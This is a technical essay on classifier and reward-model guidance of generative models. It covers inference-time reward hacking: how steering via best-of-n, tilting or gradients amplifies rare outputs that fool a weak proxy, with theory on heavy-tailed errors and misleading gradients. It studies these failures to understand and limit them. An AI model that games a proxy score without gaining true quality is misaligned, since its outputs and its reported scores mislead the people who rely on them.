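# When a weak classifier steers a stronger generator into fooling the classifier

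## How a classifier steers a generator

Classifier guidance controls what a generative model produces without retraining it. A second model, usually much smaller, estimates whether an output has some wanted attribute, and its estimate shifts the first model's choices during generation. In an extreme case, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Their sentiment classifier, trained on movie reviews, had about a thousand parameters per attribute. Given the opening "The chicken" and no steering, GPT-2 wrote about chicken on a grill and then about a building project in Portland. When steered towards positive sentiment, it praised a moist, perfectly cooked dish. Negative steering led it to turn "chicken" into "chickenpox" and go on to describe a terrible flu season.

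GPT-2 is the generator here and the sentiment model is the guidance classifier. The probabilities that the generator gives to outputs when nothing steers it are its base distribution. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, joins the two models. Write x for an output, a for the attribute, p(x) for the base distribution and p(a|x) for the probability that x has the attribute. Then

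p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

where ∝ means "proportional to": dividing by a constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The left side is the distribution a user wants to sample from, namely the generator's usual outputs restricted to those with the attribute. Suppose the generator gives a lukewarm sentence a probability of 0.02 and a warm one 0.01, while the classifier puts their chances of being positive at 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.002 and 0.009, so the warm sentence goes from half as likely as its rival to four and a half times as likely.

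Most methods add a dial, the guidance strength s, as an exponent on the classifier's term:

p(x) · p(a|x)^s

At s = 0 the classifier has no effect, and samples come from the base distribution. At s = 2 the warm sentence is about forty times as likely as the lukewarm one. Raising s tends to improve outputs up to a point and harm them beyond it. Whether the result still counts as Bayesian is partly a matter of taste. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) does not adjust the strength, because doing so departs from the Bayesian factorization. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) in effect treats p(a|x)^s, once rescaled, as a sharper classifier, and uses values of s as high as 10. I think both are right about different things. The new distribution is well defined, but its samples are no longer typical positive texts. They lean towards the texts that the classifier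 scores most confidently.

A reward model, which gives a graded score r(x) instead of a class probability, can replace the classifier. The product becomes p(x) · exp(s · r(x)), and setting r(x) = log p(a|x) gives back the formula above. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) starts from the optimization problem that this distribution solves, which is to maximize the expected score minus 1/s times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered distribution has moved from the base distribution. A larger s therefore reduces the penalty for moving away from the base distribution.

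### Three ways to apply the rule

Practical methods approximate the product because nobody can compute it exactly for a long text. Making the probabilities sum to one requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

One approach follows a gradient. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so, as the mathematical introduction *Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, the direction of steepest increase splits into two parts:

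∇ log p(x|a) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(a|x)

The p(x) term points towards outputs that are more probable under the generator. The other term is s times the guidance gradient, which is the direction of change that raises the classifier's score fastest. Each step moves the output slightly in the direction of the two terms' sum. This suits images because pixels, unlike words, can change by small amounts. For text, Dathathri and colleagues instead adjusted GPT-2's hidden states (the internal numbers from which it computes the next word). Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, use the gradient more sparingly, to pick single "nudging" words that their program inserts where the generator's next-word probabilities are most spread out. Gradients can lead to outputs that the generator would almost never produce unaided, but using them requires access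 to the classifier's internals, and often to the generator's as well.

Reweighting instead works on the next token, which is a word or part of one. In FUDGE, the generator first assigns its usual probabilities. A light classifier then takes each of the 200 most likely candidates and estimates the chance that the *finished* text will have the attribute if that token comes next. The program multiplies the two numbers, rescales the products and draws a token from the result. In Yang and Klein's example, the attribute is formality, the candidates include "want", and the program draws "prefer". The method needs only the output probabilities from the generator. But the classifier has to score a text that is mostly unwritten. An exact weight would average over every possible continuation, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*,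 point out that token-level methods do not match it.

The crudest method, called best-of-n, is to draw n complete outputs from the unsteered generator, score them all and keep the top one. Here n plays roughly the same role as s. Best-of-n did best among the steering methods that Chittepu and colleagues compared, but it can only select from what the generator already produces. When Dathathri and colleagues ranked ordinary GPT-2 samples by topic, the share that human annotators found on topic rose only from 11.1% to 15.8%. Ranking by sentiment worked much better (19.3% to 41.5%), because ordinary GPT-2 text already contains plenty of negative sentences, for example.

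### Diffusion models

Guidance had its best-known success with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In training, a program adds random noise to real images, from a light grain to pure static, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts with static. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the program removes a little of it, until a picture remains. Dhariwal and Nichol mostly used 250 steps for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

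At each round the network supplies a mean μ and a spread Σ for the slightly cleaner image. Guidance moves the mean to

μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y|x_t)

where x_t is the current noisy image and y is a class label such as "Pembroke Welsh corgi". The classifier therefore acts on half-formed pictures, hundreds of times per image. A classifier that had seen only clean photographs would be a poor guide through static, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on images with the same noise that the generator faces.

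Diffusion models now generate text too. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) uses a reward model's gradient to guide language models that fill in masked tokens over a series of rounds. The method is designed for speed, because backpropagating through the reward model in every round takes a lot of compute. It is up to 4.4 times faster than guiding one token at a time.

### Proxy score and target quality

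Sampling from the Bayes product gives the user what they want only if p(a|x) is the true probability. In practice, a network trained on a finite set of labels estimates p(a|x). The target quality is what the user wants, such as text that people find positive, and the proxy score is the classifier's or reward model's estimate of it. According to Khalaf and colleagues, this estimate is always imperfect because good human labels are scarce and goals like helpfulness are hard to turn into a number. In Dhariwal and Nichol's first experiments, at s = 1, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50% for the final images, but the images did not look like that class to people.

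Exploitation is steering that raises the proxy score without raising the target quality. Much of the literature calls this "reward hacking", but definitions differ, which affects which cases count. Lin and Zhang use the term for high scores despite low actual quality. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) measures the average error of the proxy score on the outputs that steering selects. Khalaf and colleagues also require that, past some threshold, true quality falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. If the score doubles and quality stays the same, that is exploitation as defined here, but it doesn't meet their definition.

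A fooling output scores high with the classifier but lacks the target quality. For example, a classifier trained on movie reviews might rate a bitter restaurant review as 99% positive because it is full of words like "gripping" and "unforgettable". The review may still be written in good English. Steered outputs can also fail in other ways, and experiments often show one kind of failure without the others.

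A degenerate output is repetitive, incoherent or distorted, but it may still have the attribute. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates meeting the control condition from fluency, helpfulness and diversity. It gives this reply to a request for gardening advice: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow." A topic classifier would be correct to pass it. Degeneration also happens without a classifier. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes repetitive and overly predictable text as a common result of always choosing the most likely continuation. Broken text after steering is a warning sign, but we can't call it exploitation without knowing what happened to the score and the attribute.

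Loss of variety is a different problem because it is a property of a set of outputs, each of which may be fine. Dhariwal and Nichol measured it with precision (the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones) and recall (the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones). Guidance at s = 1 raised precision from 0.69 to 0.82 and cut recall from 0.63 to 0.52 in a generator that already took class labels as input. Even with a perfect classifier, guidance with s above 1 would favour the clearest examples of a class over other genuine ones.

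### In what sense the classifier is weaker

Size is the easiest sense to count.

| Work | Generator | Classifier or reward model | Size ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dathathri and colleagues | 345 million | about 1,000 per attribute | about 345,000 |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 44 million | about 32 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol (256×256 images) | 554 million | 54 million | about 10 |
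| Lin and Zhang (larger pair) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1 |

The top row somewhat overstates the gap because the sentiment classifier takes GPT-2's hidden states as input. It applies its thousand parameters to what GPT-2 has already computed with its 345 million.

A classifier can also be weak because of its training data. Khalaf and colleagues trained their 44-million-parameter reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of responses, and in some runs added 25% noise to the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier didn't have this weakness, because it learned from the same image collection as the generator. But it took less computing to train. For 256×256 images, it took 46 days on one V100 graphics chip, compared with 916 for the generator.

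A classifier can also be useful outside the domain it was trained on. Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier trained only on movie reviews to steer text from prompts about subjects such as potatoes and prison systems, and still got the intended sentiment. In a stronger case, Yang and Klein steered GPT-2 to complete Shakespearean couplets, using classifiers trained on ordinary GPT-2 text that contained essentially no correct couplets. 44% of the steered completions passed a separate rule-based check of metre, rhyme and sentence ending, while none of the unsteered ones did.

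A classifier is not safe just because it is as large as the generator. Lin and Zhang pair models of the same size and still treat reward hacking as a problem to solve. The risk depends on how the classifier errs on the outputs that steering reaches, and parameter count is at best a rough guide to those errors.

### Where the search pressure comes from

Best-of-n shows most clearly that a classifier can be fooled without anyone trying to fool it. The generator draws its samples as it would without the classifier, which only affects which one is kept. Suppose all the samples are equally good and the classifier's scores differ only by random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top score then rises with n without any gain in quality. On average, it exceeds the true value by about 1.5 among 10 samples, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues compare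 this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the item most. *Privacy Without Regret* shows that, under the same assumption of normal errors, the gap between score and quality grows without bound as n increases.

Gradient steering searches harder, because it computes which change would raise the score and makes it. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that guided image sampling can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier, a deliberate search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The textbook treatment in *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's term the "adversarial gradient". Dathathri and colleagues warn that their method, left unchecked, soon produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the text moves into low-probability regions, so they add terms that pull it back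 towards ordinary GPT-2 text.

In all of these methods, the attack comes from the sampling procedure. The generator's weights stay frozen, and it has no representation of the classifier. When the classifier is switched off, the next output comes from the base distribution again.

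## Theory: why stronger steering helps at first and then hurts

Suppose the classifier's scores are fixed, mistakes included, and only the guidance strength s changes. With the normalizing sum written out as Z_s, the steered distribution is

q_s(x) = p(x) · p(a|x)^s / Z_s, where Z_s = Σ p(x) · p(a|x)^s

Statisticians call q_s a tilted distribution. Two outputs with the same score keep the same relative odds at every s. If one output scores twice as high as another, each unit of s doubles its relative odds, so at s = 10 they are about a thousand times what they were at s = 0. A large s therefore turns small differences in score into large differences in probability, whether or not the classifier was right about them.

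### The link to a KL penalty

Why does the tilted distribution maximize the average score minus 1/s times the KL divergence? Let r(x) = log p(a|x), let q be any distribution over outputs, and let E_q stand for an average under q. Writing out the KL divergence between q and the tilted distribution gives

KL(q‖q_s) = KL(q‖p) − s · E_q[r] + log Z_s

which rearranges to

E_q[r] − (1/s) · KL(q‖p) = (1/s) · (log Z_s − KL(q‖q_s))

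The left side is the quantity to maximize. Only the last term on the right depends on q. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so q_s is the only distribution that maximizes the left side. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses the same result to connect steering with fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights. Fine-tuning on human preferences usually maximizes a reward model's score minus a KL penalty, so its target is also a tilted distribution. Steering methods such as that of Dathathri and colleagues try to sample from that distribution without retraining the generator. The paper also distinguishes between choosing the wrong target distribution and sampling badly from the right one. The theory in this section is about the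 first kind of failure. It assumes a perfect sampler, so any harm from errors in the gradient is additional.

As s rises, the average log score can keep rising while quality falls. The derivative of the average of r with respect to s is the variance of r under q_s, which is never negative, so the average log score can't fall as s rises, however bad the classifier is. The derivative of the average target quality is the *covariance* of quality and r under q_s. Quality therefore improves only while, among the outputs generated at the current s, the higher-scoring ones also tend to be better. A classifier can meet that condition at s = 1 and fail it at s = 10, because the outputs it is ranking have changed.

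### A worked example

Suppose a generator produces three kinds of output, and a classifier scores each for a target quality. Ordinary outputs lack the quality and score 0.05. Genuine outputs have it and score 0.8. Fooling outputs lack it but score 0.99. Without steering, the total probabilities of the three kinds are 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001 respectively. The classifier looks excellent on these unsteered outputs, since it labels 99.9% of them correctly with a cut-off of 0.5.

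| s | Ordinary | Genuine | Fooling | Mean classifier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 35.7% | 63.5% | 0.8% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 97.9% | 1.9% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.0% | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.81 |
| 22 | 0.0% | 47.9% | 52.1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 85.7% | 0.96 |

At s = 1 the three weights are about 0.045, 0.08 and 0.001, which gives the shares in the second row. At first, steering mostly removes ordinary outputs, which the classifier judges correctly. The genuine share peaks at about 98% near s = 3.1. After that, almost no ordinary outputs remain, and stronger steering mainly moves probability from genuine outputs, which score 0.8, to fooling outputs, which score 0.99. The mean score rises from 0.81 to 0.96 between s = 10 and s = 30 entirely because of this shift, so someone watching only the score would wrongly conclude that steering was still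 working.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this growth of a rare error into a common one "amplification". Safety filters are also vulnerable to it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that a filter may wrongly accept a few unsafe responses, and that a search for the highest reward among the accepted responses may then favour the unsafe ones.

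Fooling outputs overtake genuine ones when the two weights are equal. With p_g and p_f for the base probabilities of genuine and fooling outputs, and c_g and c_f for their scores, that happens at

s* = ln(p_g / p_f) / ln(c_f / c_g) = ln(100) / ln(1.2375) ≈ 21.6

Making fooling outputs rarer raises the crossing only slowly, because the crossing grows with the logarithm of their rarity. If they were ten times rarer, it would move from 21.6 to 32.4, and at one in a million it would be about 54. The score gap matters more. If fooling outputs scored 0.9 instead of 0.99, the crossing would move to 39, and at 0.81 to about 370. At 0.8 or below, they would never overtake genuine outputs. Low scores for genuine outputs are also dangerous, because they widen the gap. If the classifier gave genuine outputs only 0.5, the crossing would fall to 6.7.

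Because a probability can't exceed 1, the gap is limited for a classifier but not for an unbounded reward model. For a graded score, the denominator is r_f − r_g, so fooling outputs that score 5 points higher than genuine ones overtake them at s = 0.92.

### The same example with best-of-n

Best-of-n picks a fooling output whenever at least one turns up among the n samples. It picks a genuine one when no fooling output turns up but at least one genuine output does, which has probability

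0.999^n − 0.899^n

This is a case of the general formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The chance of selecting an output is F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that a random sample scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that it scores lower.

The genuine share rises from 10% at n = 1 to 65% at n = 10, peaks at 95% near n = 44, then falls to 90% at n = 100 and 37% at n = 1,000. Fooling outputs overtake genuine ones at about n = 693. The curve has the same shape as before, but the size of the score gap no longer matters because best-of-n uses only the ranking. A fooling output that scored 0.81 would win just as often as one that scored 0.99. Rarity gives more protection here, at least when counted in samples. If fooling outputs were ten times rarer, it would take roughly ten times as many samples for them to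 overtake genuine ones.

To compare n with s, one can ask how far each moves the output distribution. Let u be an output's percentile in the classifier's ranking, written as a number between 0 and 1. A single sample has a uniformly distributed u, and the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence between these two densities is log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n for the best of n, the result is

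log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000 (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Researchers had often treated this expression as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same output twice and no two outputs tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to other measures of divergence.

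The three-group example has many ties, so its true KL divergence at n = 1,000 is about 4.6 nats instead of 5.9. That is modest by the field's standards, yet 63% of the selected outputs fool the classifier. A modest KL divergence limits how much the output distribution can have changed, but it doesn't measure whether the outputs improved.

### When quality has a single peak

Khalaf and colleagues try to find general conditions under which this rise and fall must happen. They consider a method with one setting θ, such as n, where a larger θ raises both the expected proxy score and the KL divergence. Their definition of inference-time reward hacking requires a value of θ beyond which expected true quality is always lower than at that value. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold. In the worked example, the threshold is about s = 3.1, or n = 44, long before most outputs fool the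 classifier.

Their Theorem 1 first replaces each proxy score by its percentile, so that the scores of unsteered outputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. It then has three conditions:

- For any two outputs, raising θ must increase the odds of the higher-scoring one relative to the lower-scoring one.
- The rate at which an output's log probability changes with θ must increase with its score.
- True quality must be bounded. (They also take it to be non-negative, which is only a matter of adding a constant.)

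According to the theorem, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The four possible patterns are therefore: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline (reward hacking), decline followed by improvement (called "reward grokking"), and decline from the start. Reward hacking occurs when the classifier's scores rise with quality at the bottom of the ranking but fall as quality rises at the top. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because hacking follows only if the top of the ranking is bad.

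A more serious problem is that the conclusion does not follow for every bounded measure of quality. Suppose the example has a fourth group of superb outputs, which have a base probability of one in a million and which the classifier correctly ranks above everything else. Best-of-n still meets the theorem's conditions on the sampling method, but the share of good outputs now has two turning points. It rises from 10% to about 95% at n = 44, falls to about 1% at n = 10,000, and rises again to nearly 100% at n = 10 million. The proof counts sign changes using a result that applies to a fixed function, but the function here changes with θ.

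Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a version that holds. Plot average true quality against score percentile and call the curve Q(u). The expected quality of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

and V(n) can't have more turning points than Q(u). If Q never falls, neither does V, and if Q has a single peak, V has at most one. Selection can smooth out the classifier's failures but can't create new ones. This matters in practice because a single peak permits a simple rule: stop adding samples once one more stops helping. With several peaks, the rule may stop at the wrong one. Gui and colleagues note that an average over easy and hard prompts can have several peaks even if each prompt's own curve has one.

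### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a sampler and a way to choose its setting. The sampler, Best-of-Poisson, is best-of-n with a random n. A program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ (a standard distribution for counts), adds one, generates that many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. On the percentile scale, the selected output has density

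(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1))

This is very close to a tilted distribution, which has a density proportional to e^(λu) on that scale, with λ in the role of s. When the two have the same expected proxy score, their KL divergences from the base distribution differ by at most 0.007. So a method that has one parameter and draws μ + 1 samples on average comes close to a distribution that nobody can sample exactly. But the tilt acts on percentiles, so it doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between raw scores, which largely determined s* above.

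They also study soft best-of-n, which generates n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr). At λ = 0 this is an ordinary sample from the generator, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n.

HedgeTune then finds the setting at which quality peaks. It needs a set of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates how expected true quality changes with the setting, and solves for the point where the change is zero. For best-of-n that means finding the n for which

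∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

HedgeTune needs true scores, which are hard to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, for example from a stronger reward model that would be too slow for everyday use. Someone who has only the weak classifier therefore can't use HedgeTune. The method also relies on the single-peak assumption, because without it a zero of that expression could be a local peak or even a trough.

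In the toy example, the proxy score is x and true quality is proportional to x^12 · (1 − x), which peaks at about x = 0.92 and then falls to zero at x = 1. If true quality is scaled to a maximum of 1, a random output averages 0.19. With best-of-n, the average rises to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80.

In a second experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model scored them. Khalaf and colleagues treated these scores as the truth and made flawed proxies by reversing the order of the top-scoring 5% to 20% of summaries. They counted a selection as a success if its true score beat a random summary's by at least 10%. Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson both improved and then got worse. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ did about 10% better than plain best-of-n from about n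 = 50 onwards.

The most realistic test used the 44-million-parameter reward models described earlier. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, labelled their training data and also served as the measure of true quality. Each small model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and Khalaf and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. Hacking appeared in some runs with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with 25% label noise or less training data. Where it appeared, tuning n, μ or λ found the point where true quality peaked. In other runs, true quality fell from the first extra sample, so the best setting was not to steer at all. In a few runs, true quality declined and later improved. The results support the general picture, though they measure agreement with AlpacaRM rather than with people.

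### Heavy-tailed errors

Capping the KL divergence from the base distribution is meant to limit exploitation, but it can fail when the proxy score has heavy-tailed errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, such as e^(−t) or e^(−t/100). The paper proves that, in this case, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base distribution, with practically no gain in true quality.

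The construction shifts a little probability to outputs with enormous errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and we want to raise the average score by at least 10. Producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs does this with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats, while producing errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of outputs does it with only 0.0024 nats. Making the outputs rarer and more extreme therefore achieves the same gain with less divergence. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e^(−t), this no longer helps, because both versions require about 10 nats. In general, if the errors and true quality are both light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score.

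The tilted distribution also fails when the score is heavy-tailed. The sum Z_s is then infinite for every s above zero, so the distribution is undefined. Real generators have finitely many outputs of limited length, so their Z_s is finite, but a few extreme outputs can still have nearly all of the probability.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe. Basic classifier guidance has this protection because log p(a|x) can't rise above zero. The danger is greater with unbounded reward models, or with a classifier's raw output before it is converted into a probability. But a bounded score doesn't prevent ordinary exploitation. Every score in the worked example lies between 0 and 1, and fooling outputs still win. The theorem establishes only that bad distributions with low divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues say that where optimization ends up depends on the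 training process, and that with an ordinary KL penalty the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together.

For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues work out how the tail of the error distribution affects quality when true quality is bounded and independent of the error. With normally distributed errors, quality approaches its maximum as the number of samples grows. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of Student's t-distribution, quality eventually returns to the average of the unsteered generator. Very large normal errors are so improbable that high quality is the better explanation for part of an extreme score. With heavy tails, a slightly larger extreme error is almost as probable as a slightly smaller one, so the score stops being informative about quality.

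Kwa and colleagues examined whether real errors are heavy-tailed in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but were harder to classify on random strings of tokens. On this evidence, heavy tails don't explain the declines in quality that other researchers have measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the declines occur because the independence assumption is wrong, since whatever raises the error may also lower the quality.

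Even a slight dependence of the proxy's errors on quality can cause trouble. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but has normal errors with variance 4 for middling ones (quality between −1 and 1). The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But if a program accepts only outputs above a very high score, nearly all of them come from the middling group, because only their scores can be inflated. Quality then can't rise much above 1, however strict the program is. Gui and colleagues prove a harsher version, in which the errors vary most for bad outputs and best-of-n ends up worse than picking at random, even though every error is normally distributed. In one of the simulations where this kind of error made quality decline, the proxy still ranked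 83% of pairs correctly.

### What ordinary tests miss

Predicting the turning point for a real classifier requires the base probability and the score of its fooling outputs, and standard tests measure neither. In the worked example, the mean squared error on unsteered outputs is 0.007, and fooling outputs contribute only about a seventh of that. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model by this kind of average error and proves that best-of-n can still deteriorate once n passes a critical value. It also shows that the same average error can do more harm when the generator rarely produces good outputs. In the worst case, the loss that no selection method can avoid grows with the square root of the product of the average squared error and a "coverage" factor, which is larger when the desired outputs are rarer.

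Testing more samples helps only to a limited extent. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking has little effect until n is around 1/δ. In the worked example, a test on 1,000 unsteered outputs has a 37% chance of missing the fooling group. If that group had a probability of one in a million, the test would almost certainly miss it, yet a tilt of s = 54 would be enough to make it as likely as the genuine outputs.

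Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average, and all 6 were on a programming task. One of the affected models was Nemotron-340B, which has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their specialized measure at predicting where limiting n would help. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary tests, but only for searches of up to 32 samples.

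Another limit of the theory is that it assumes a perfect sampler, which always gives p(x) its full weight. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average for the Llama model's own texts, but Llama gave it a probability of about e^(−1340). Exact tilting would need an s of roughly 700 before it was likely to produce such a sequence. A search that follows the score's gradient and gives p(x) little weight can reach it directly.

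## Theory: why an accurate classifier can point the wrong way

A gradient sampler uses only the slope of the classifier's score, called the guidance gradient, and never the score itself. But ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct labels, which depends on the probabilities at the training examples and not on how they change around those examples.

A one-dimensional example shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose an output is a single number x, and the true log probability of the attribute is 0.5x plus a constant over some range. Now suppose the classifier has a small ripple, so that it computes

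0.5x + (1/n) · sin(nx)

plus the same constant. Its error never exceeds 1/n. Its slope, however, is 0.5 + cos(nx), which swings between −0.5 and 1.5 however large n is, because differentiation multiplies the ripple's height by its frequency. At n = 1,000, every log probability is correct to within 0.001, yet over a third of the range the slope is negative and a gradient step moves x away from the attribute. A ripple of height 1/√n is worse. At n = 10,000 its height is only 0.01, but its slope reaches 100.

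### Changing the slope without changing the predictions

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) argues that a classifier's gradients, which researchers often use to show which pixels a decision depended on, may have little to do with that decision. A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^g(x), which cancels. The probabilities, loss and accuracy therefore stay the same for every input, but each logit's gradient changes by ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function.

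This affects programs that steer by raw logits, but classifier guidance uses the gradient of the log probability, where g also cancels. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite the result against ordinary classifier guidance and conclude that training is "oblivious to arbitrary changes in model gradients". I think the conclusion is roughly right but needs a different argument. Srinivas and Fleuret give one in their appendix, where they add a ripple ε · sin(mx) to the loss. The loss then changes by at most ε, while the gradient, summed over all D input values, can change by as much as m · ε · D. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so with ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000 the total change can reach 3,072. On a finite training set, the loss can even stay exactly the same while the gradient changes, because the added function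 can be zero at every training image and still have any slope there.

They also note that when a classifier is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so small errors left over from training can dominate the gradient. This is a problem for guidance because successful steering makes the classifier confident, and a large s then multiplies the remaining gradient, including these errors.

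Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients of real networks are still useful because a classifier's logits also define an implicit model of what each class looks like, and ordinary training happens to bring this model roughly into line with real images. To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Starting from random inputs, they followed each network's logit gradients towards a class and gave the results to a separately trained classifier.

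| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognized as the intended class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With a penalty on steep gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Implicit model pushed towards the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Implicit model pushed away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The last network was more accurate than the third, but its gradients produced recognizable images less than a quarter as often. None of the images looked realistic. The experiment used no generator, so the last column measures the effect of the gradients alone. The penalty on steep gradients worked best, which suggests that smoothness is important.

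### A vanishing KL error with a persistent guidance error

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, turn the ripple into a theorem about diffusion models. They compare two errors at a given noise level. The classifier's KL error is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's estimates. (It is unrelated to the KL divergence from the base distribution in the previous section.) Cross-entropy equals this error plus a constant, so training reduces it. The guidance error is

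E‖∇ log p(y|x) − ∇ log p̂(y|x)‖²

where p̂ is the classifier's estimate and the average runs over noisy images of the wanted class y.

Their construction starts from the true probabilities. In a region where p(y|x) stays below some ceiling under 1, they multiply it by 1 + δ · sin(n·x₁), where x₁ is the first coordinate of x, and rescale the other labels so that the total is still one. The KL error is at most a constant times δ, so it vanishes as δ does. Differentiating the logarithm shows that the ripple adds this term to the gradient:

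δ · n · cos(n·x₁) / (1 + δ · sin(n·x₁))

Because cos² averages one half over many ripples, the guidance error is about δ²n²/2 times the share of class-y images in the rippled region. As n increases, this error approaches a positive constant if δ = 1/n and grows in proportion to n if δ = 1/√n. The theorem requires only that p(y|x) is differentiable and that the label is uncertain for some class-y images.

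Sahu and colleagues checked this with two-dimensional data and a true probability of 0.5 + 0.3 · tanh(x₁), which lies between 0.2 and 0.8. They raised n from 10 to 1,000.

| Ripple height δ | KL error | Guidance error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/n | falls from about 0.002 to 0.0000002 | stays near 0.341 |
| 1/√n | falls from about 0.02 to 0.0002 | rises from about 4 to 330 |

The true gradient in this set-up has a mean square of only about 0.18. Even in the first row, where the classifier's probabilities are almost perfect, the error is nearly twice as large.

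A large guidance error doesn't necessarily ruin the samples, though. The ripple pushes alternately forwards and backwards, and a sampler that takes very small, noisy steps crosses so many ripples that the pushes largely cancel. With bigger steps, the pushes act as extra noise. Sahu and colleagues use the guidance error as one term in an upper limit on how far the final samples are from the correct distribution, so the actual damage may be much smaller. I would worry more about gradient errors that keep the same direction over a long distance, because those add up.

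### What smoothness guarantees

Ripples can combine small heights with large slopes only because they bend sharply. A classical inequality bounds the slope of a function on the line by √(2hc), where h is the function's maximum size and c is its maximum curvature. For the ripple (1/n) · sin(nx), h is 1/n and c is n, so the bound stays at √2 as n grows. If the curvature is capped, the slope must shrink to zero as the height does.

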